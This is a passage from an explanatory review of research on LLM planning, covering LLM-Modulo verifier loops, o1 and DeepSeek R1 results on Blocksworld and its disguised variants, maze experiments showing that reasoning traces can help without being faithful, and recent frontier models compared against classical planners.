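Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, combined these ideas into a general design. It works as a loop:

1. The LLM reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. A translator, which can itself be an LLM, puts the plan into a form that the checking programs can read.
3. Several checkers, called *critics*, examine it. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether each action is possible or the trip fits the budget. Soft critics judge style and preferences, and these can be LLMs.
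4. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it. Otherwise a controller combines the objections into a new prompt and the LLM tries again, up to a fixed limit.

People help build the rules once for each domain and clarify the request once for each problem. They deliberately stay out of the loop, because someone who keeps prompting a model until the answer looks right may be unknowingly supplying the answer, as people did when they questioned Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

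The main test outside Blocksworld was TravelPlanner, Jian Xie and colleagues' benchmark of trip requests. One request is for three days in Myrtle Beach, starting from Washington, on a budget of $1,400. The model gets lists of flights, rooms, restaurants and sights, and must satisfy the user's demands and some common-sense rules, such as varying the restaurants. For this request, GPT-4o-mini chose a room that broke the landlord's minimum-stay rule and a breakfast that wasn't in the data. The critics flagged both faults, and the controller prompted the model for a revised plan.

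In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) ran 180 requests with up to ten rounds each. GPT-4-Turbo's success rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 0% to 5%. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) is a fuller evaluation that found similar gains for newer models and added three scheduling tasks.

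| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o in the loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trips between cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting friends | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

These comparisons give the loop an advantage. The critics were the benchmarks' own scoring programs, so the model in the loop had up to ten attempts with feedback after each, while the model alone had one attempt and no feedback. Judging by the Blocksworld results, extra attempts alone would explain part of the gain. The setup is legitimate, since a real travel service could also check budgets and flight times before showing anyone a plan. But the higher scores measure the whole system and don't show that the model plans better.

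Even so, the loop failed on about three quarters of the TravelPlanner requests, which people can reportedly solve every time. In a separate run, deleting rooms that the critics had already ruled out raised GPT-4o's score from 21.1% to 36.1%.

### What the loop guarantees

If the hard critics are $C_1, \dots, C_k$, the system returns a plan $\pi$ only when

$$C_1(\pi) \land C_2(\pi) \land \dots \land C_k(\pi)$$

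is true. No plan gets through that one of these critics would reject, however poor the LLM is. Kambhampati and colleagues are clear that this doesn't guarantee a plan will be found, because that depends on the LLM eventually proposing a good one. In Mystery Blocksworld it seldom did, even with VAL's feedback.

The formula also doesn't guarantee that the critics check what the user wants. The meeting task asks for a schedule that meets as many friends as possible, but the critic Gundawar and colleagues describe only checks that each meeting can take place. A schedule with a single feasible meeting could pass. In the calendar task, the benchmark's original scoring program accepted only one answer per problem, even when several times suited everyone, and the researchers had to rewrite it. Their statement that every output is "guaranteed correct" therefore means correct according to the critics.

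There is little reason to use the LLM-Modulo loop when a problem has a complete formal description. Kambhampati and his co-authors concede that a conventional planner can then be orders of magnitude more efficient, and the household and Logistics results with Fast Downward are consistent with this. Their case for LLM-Modulo is based on problems that planners' formal languages can't express or that nobody has fully formalized.

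But those are also the problems least likely to have a sound verifier. Bohnet and colleagues object that it is unrealistic to assume a perfect checker for most planning tasks of interest. The reply in the LLM-Modulo paper is that no single critic has to cover everything. The paper compares the design to NASA mission planning, where each specialist, human or automated, can only certify "no objection" from one point of view. Critics can also be simulators, and LLMs can help write them. In the first travel study, GPT-4-Turbo wrote critics for budgets, room types and several other rules, and these critics needed only small fixes, mostly to syntax, to match the existing ones.

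This reply makes the method usable on more tasks but weakens its guarantee. A plan that passes ten partial critics may still fail for a reason that none of them checks. In the experiment with GPT-4-Turbo, the researchers already had correct critics to compare the model's versions with, which a new task would lack. In his 2024 tutorial, Kambhampati similarly reminds researchers who rely on simulators that these "don't fall from the sky".

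Recent work has made the checking more powerful. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), an LLM writes a program that solves a whole planning domain and a proof that the program is correct for every valid problem in that domain. The proof checker Lean then verifies the proof. *Soteria* (2026) verifies the plans of LLM agents that call outside tools. Before the agent acts, the verifier Dafny checks that every tool call meets its preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible run obeys the stated policies. These checks rely on a written contract for each tool, so a verified plan can still fail if a tool violates its contract.

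## Reasoning models and what later tests found

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1, in September 2024. Within about a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati had tested it on PlanBench's small Blocksworld problems and reported the results in *LLMs Still Can’t Plan; Can LRMs?* ("LRM" stands for large reasoning model). A longer preprint, *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, followed in October. The journal TMLR published the final version, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025).

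On the standard problems, o1-preview did far better than any model the group had tested before. The smaller, cheaper o1-mini did about as well as the best ordinary LLMs in Blocksworld and much better than they did in Mystery Blocksworld.

| Problems | o1-preview | o1-mini | Average time, o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 587/600 (97.8%) | 340/600 (56.6%) | 40 seconds |
| Mystery Blocksworld, misleading words | 317/600 (52.8%) | 115/600 (19.1%) | 83 seconds |
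| Mystery Blocksworld, random strings | 224/600 (37.3%) | – | 111 seconds |

The planner Fast Downward solved all of these problems in about a quarter of a second each. The group made up new random strings for the last row, in case o1's training data included the published disguises. o1's score fell, but earlier models had solved almost none of these problems without an example.

In the glossary test, also reported in the September paper, GPT-4 solved only 10% of the Mystery problems even with a translation of the disguised terms in its prompt. That was far below its score in ordinary Blocksworld, so the strange vocabulary wasn't its only difficulty.

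### Where o1 failed

The group also tested o1-preview on 110 larger Blocksworld problems, each with 6 to 20 blocks and requiring at least 20 steps. It solved 23.6% of them, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. The number of hidden reasoning tokens (the pieces of text that o1 writes before its answer) stopped rising on harder problems. The group suspected that OpenAI had capped the number, which may partly explain the results.

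They then made 100 of the small problems impossible by adding a requirement that contradicted the rest of the goal, such as wanting both A on B and B on A. In ordinary Blocksworld, o1-preview recognised 27% of these as unsolvable, returned an empty plan without explanation for 19%, and gave a full plan that couldn't work for the other 54%. With random strings, it recognised only 16%, and it also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. Earlier models had rarely made this second kind of error because they hardly ever said that a problem was impossible.

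o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 problems, more than twenty times as much as GPT-4. Users paid for the hidden tokens but could not read them or limit their number. The group's bill for the o1 experiments reached $1,897.55 in less than a week.

Valmeekam and his co-authors called o1 a "quantum improvement" and were willing to describe it as an approximate reasoner, whereas they had called earlier LLMs approximate retrievers. But they thought accuracy alone was a misleading measure, because o1 was slow and expensive and could not guarantee that its plans were correct. In the final version of the paper, they report that spending the same money on extra computation in other ways could do just as well, and that o1 improved further when they put it in a loop with an outside verifier.

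The complaint about price was soon out of date, at least as a comparison between language models. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) includes results for R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 solved 97% of the Blocksworld problems and 42.6% of the Mystery ones for $2.07 per 100 problems, about a twentieth of o1-preview's price.

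### Mazes with the wrong working

Unlike o1, R1 shows its intermediate text, which is full of remarks like "wait" and "aha". DeepSeek presented one such "aha moment" as a sign of sudden insight. R1 can produce dozens of pages of loose everyday language for a simple question, so nobody can rigorously check whether the text is sound reasoning. For *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues therefore trained small models from scratch on a task where a program can check every intermediate step.

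The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The intermediate text came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell $n$ that it reaches, A\* computes

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start and $h(n)$ estimates the number still to go, here by counting rows and columns to the goal and ignoring walls. It always explores the cell with the lowest total next. With the start at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), part of the record, or *trace*, could look like this:

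```
create 2 3 c1 c2
close 2 3 c1 c2
```

The first line adds cell (2, 3), which is one step from the start and an estimated two from the goal, to the list of cells to explore. The second line takes the cell off the list to explore it. A checking program replays the whole trace and rejects it if, for example, it enters a wall, jumps to a cell that isn't adjacent, or leads to a different path from the one the model gives as its answer.

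The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes at a time. They trained some models only on mazes and solutions, and others on the A\* search trace for each maze as well. For a third group, they shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with its correct solution but the trace of an unrelated maze. The table shows how many new mazes the models solved. "Corridor" mazes have no loops, "scattered" mazes have walls placed at random, and "caves" are open, looping spaces that were not in any model's training data.

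| Training | Corridor model on corridors | Corridor model on caves | Scattered model on scattered | Scattered model on caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.1% | – | – |
| Matching traces | 79.9% | 0.0% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Shuffled traces | 83.3% | 11.7% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

Training with traces helped greatly, even when the traces came from the wrong mazes. The models trained on these shuffled traces never wrote a valid one, yet they did as well as the models trained on matching traces, or better. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct solutions, widened the gap in the corridor mazes, where the shuffled model's accuracy rose to 99.5% and the matching model's to 89.6%. In the scattered mazes, the matching model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

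A further experiment shuffled only some of the traces. Accuracy fell, then recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues take this to mean that it matters more for the traces to be consistent than correct.

Some of their other conclusions are too strong. They describe a "pronounced lack of correlation" between correct solutions and valid traces, but on corridor mazes, 97.7% of the matching model's correct solutions had valid traces. The share fell to about 52% on mazes that needed much longer searches than those in a separate, smaller training set. They also say that trace length has little to do with a maze's difficulty, but the rank correlation between the two was 0.98 for corridor mazes, which resembled the model's training data.

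The experiment shows that intermediate text can raise a model's accuracy without recording how the model found its answer. One possible reason is that extra text gives the model more computation before it answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2024 paper from New York University in which strings of dots could replace a written chain of thought.

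These experiments are much weaker evidence about large commercial models. The researchers trained their models to produce irrelevant traces, whereas a company that rewards correct answers will also reinforce relevant intermediate steps if they help. The mazes may also have been easy enough for a model to solve without writing down its search, which may not be true of harder problems. A check with Qwen3 8B, a larger model already trained on ordinary text, gave broadly similar results, but that model is still small, and the researchers fine-tuned it on traces they chose. So a user shouldn't treat a commercial model's chain of thought as a reliable account of its reasoning, but these experiments don't show that it's meaningless.

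### Two arguments about training

In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati and colleagues offer another explanation of why reasoning models work. During training, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program called a verifier checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. On this view, training does in advance what LLM-Modulo does when someone asks a question, and the model guesses better because it has absorbed some of the verifier's feedback. The method only works if the model already guesses correctly some of the time, since otherwise there are no successful attempts to reward. Kambhampati and colleagues also object to training models to make their intermediate text more readable, because text that sounds like careful thought could persuade people to accept wrong answers.

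*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025), which Valmeekam co-authored, examines GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method behind R1. GRPO scores only the final answer, relative to other responses to the same question, and divides that score equally among the response's tokens. The paper argues that this amounts to sampling answers, sorting them into right and wrong, and fine-tuning the model towards the right ones and away from the wrong ones. On grade-school maths problems, Qwen3 8B reached 92.1% with GRPO and 91.5% with the simpler method. Dividing the score by length also weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer, so longer responses may be a side effect of the scoring rather than a sign of deeper thought. However, the title claims more than this, since sampling from the current model and making its failures less likely is close to what many researchers already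 mean by reinforcement learning.

### Corrêa's 360 new problems

Valmeekam's group had tested o1 on problems with up to 20 blocks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp used up to 477 blocks in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the package-delivery domain Transport. The models received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, and couldn't use any tools. VAL checked the plans, and any valid plan counted.

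A 2026 revision added newer Gemini models. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 360, first with ordinary names and then with every name replaced by a random string. LAMA and Scorpion Maidu are conventional planners, and Maidu won the competition's 2023 track for finding any valid plan.

| Model or planner | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
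| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's small lead over Maidu comes from one domain, Childsnack, which is about making and serving sandwiches. Gemini solved 44 problems there and Maidu 23, but Maidu leads by 211 to 201 across the other seven domains. The scores are also somewhat noisy. Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 Blocksworld problems with random strings but only 35 with ordinary names, and it's hard to see why random strings would make the problems easier. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the best planner therefore seem roughly level. That is still a large improvement over GPT-4, which failed on most problems with three to five blocks.

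The older models' scores match what Valmeekam found at the time. For the best current models, the results refute the claim that LLMs can't plan without outside help. Their plans also now extend far past the lengths at which o1-preview failed, and several have over 200 steps.

These results also weaken the argument from renaming. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 of its 245 successes when the names changed, so by the test that GPT-4 failed in 2023, it is reasoning a good deal. The original names still help other models more. GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its successes without them, and R1 lost about two fifths.

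### Did Gemini recognise the disguises?

A model could do well on disguised problems by identifying the familiar domain underneath and using prior knowledge of it. Corrêa and colleagues looked for this in Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning text. The model regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, but never the other four domains.

Gemini lost seven problems in the four domains it didn't identify (from 141 to 134) and seven in the four it did (from 104 to 97). If recognition explained the results, it should have lost many more in the domains it didn't identify. This is good evidence against simple recall, but it relies on the reasoning text to show what the model recognised. *Beyond Semantics* gives some reason to doubt that reasoning text can show this. The text may also have been a summary, since Google DeepMind doesn't publish its models' raw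 chains of thought, according to Quanta Magazine.

### Grading the later PlanBench scores

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on PlanBench's own Mystery Blocksworld of 97.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 33.3% for GPT-5.4, both working alone. Each figure is an average of three runs with 50 problems. These scores can't be fairly compared with o1-preview's 52.8%, because VAL graded o1's plans, while here another LLM, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each plan matched a reference answer. Such a judge can reject a valid plan because it differs from the reference, or miss an illegal step.

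GPT-5.4's score is especially doubtful. It averaged about 28% over the study's four PlanBench tasks, while the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%. Such a large gap in the smaller model's favor looks more like the result of the settings or the grading than of planning ability.

La Malfa and colleagues mainly tested a system in which LLMs write and repair a PDDL description and a conventional planner finds the plan. The system raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on Mystery Blocksworld from 33.3% to 100%, but Gemini 3 Flash's only from 97.0% to 97.3%. If the grading is roughly right, a strong enough model gains almost no accuracy from a planner on problems this small.

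Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also has a section on "PlanBench", but its charts show results from an earlier version of the study by Corrêa and colleagues. These results come from the competition domains, with 45 problems each, not from Valmeekam's benchmark. The report therefore adds no independent evidence, and its numbers are not directly comparable with older PlanBench scores.

None of these studies covers models from after the first months of 2026. Researchers still use the disguised problems. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026), for example, includes a Mystery Blocksworld test with names such as `pred7` and `act3`.

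### Costs, guarantees and the group's reply

Valmeekam's objection about efficiency still holds when reasoning models are compared with planners. Corrêa and colleagues gave each planner one processor core, 8 GiB of memory and up to 30 minutes per problem, and the planners typically took only seconds on the problems they solved. R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning text for the disguised problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

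A model also can't guarantee that its plans are valid. The 245 successes are the plans left after VAL rejected the invalid ones, so someone using Gemini for anything important would still want a verifier. Corrêa and colleagues add that conventional planners are still decisively better at finding the shortest plan. Because they counted only valid plans, their results can't show whether newer models have got better at recognising impossible problems, a task on which o1-preview did very badly.

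Kambhampati gave his current view to Quanta Magazine in July 2026, two months after an OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. "We are in wondrous times," he said of that result. He accepts that reasoning models work but thinks people have misunderstood why. His working hypothesis is that they still do something closer to retrieval than to reasoning, and that the intermediate text works like muttering to jog one's memory. Most of the time, he said, they "probably are not learning the algorithm" behind a procedure. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagreed, telling the magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". He dismissed some of the critical research, chiefly a 2025 paper from Apple, as based on obsolete models.

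The interview doesn't cover the planning results, which don't fit well with Kambhampati's hypothesis. In Blocksworld, Gemini often followed the universal algorithm (put every block on the table, then build the goal). GPT-4 couldn't apply this algorithm reliably to tall towers, even with the steps in its prompt. Even if Gemini retrieved the idea from its training data, it still had to apply it to a new arrangement of blocks and keep track of them through a long plan, which "retrieval" doesn't describe well.
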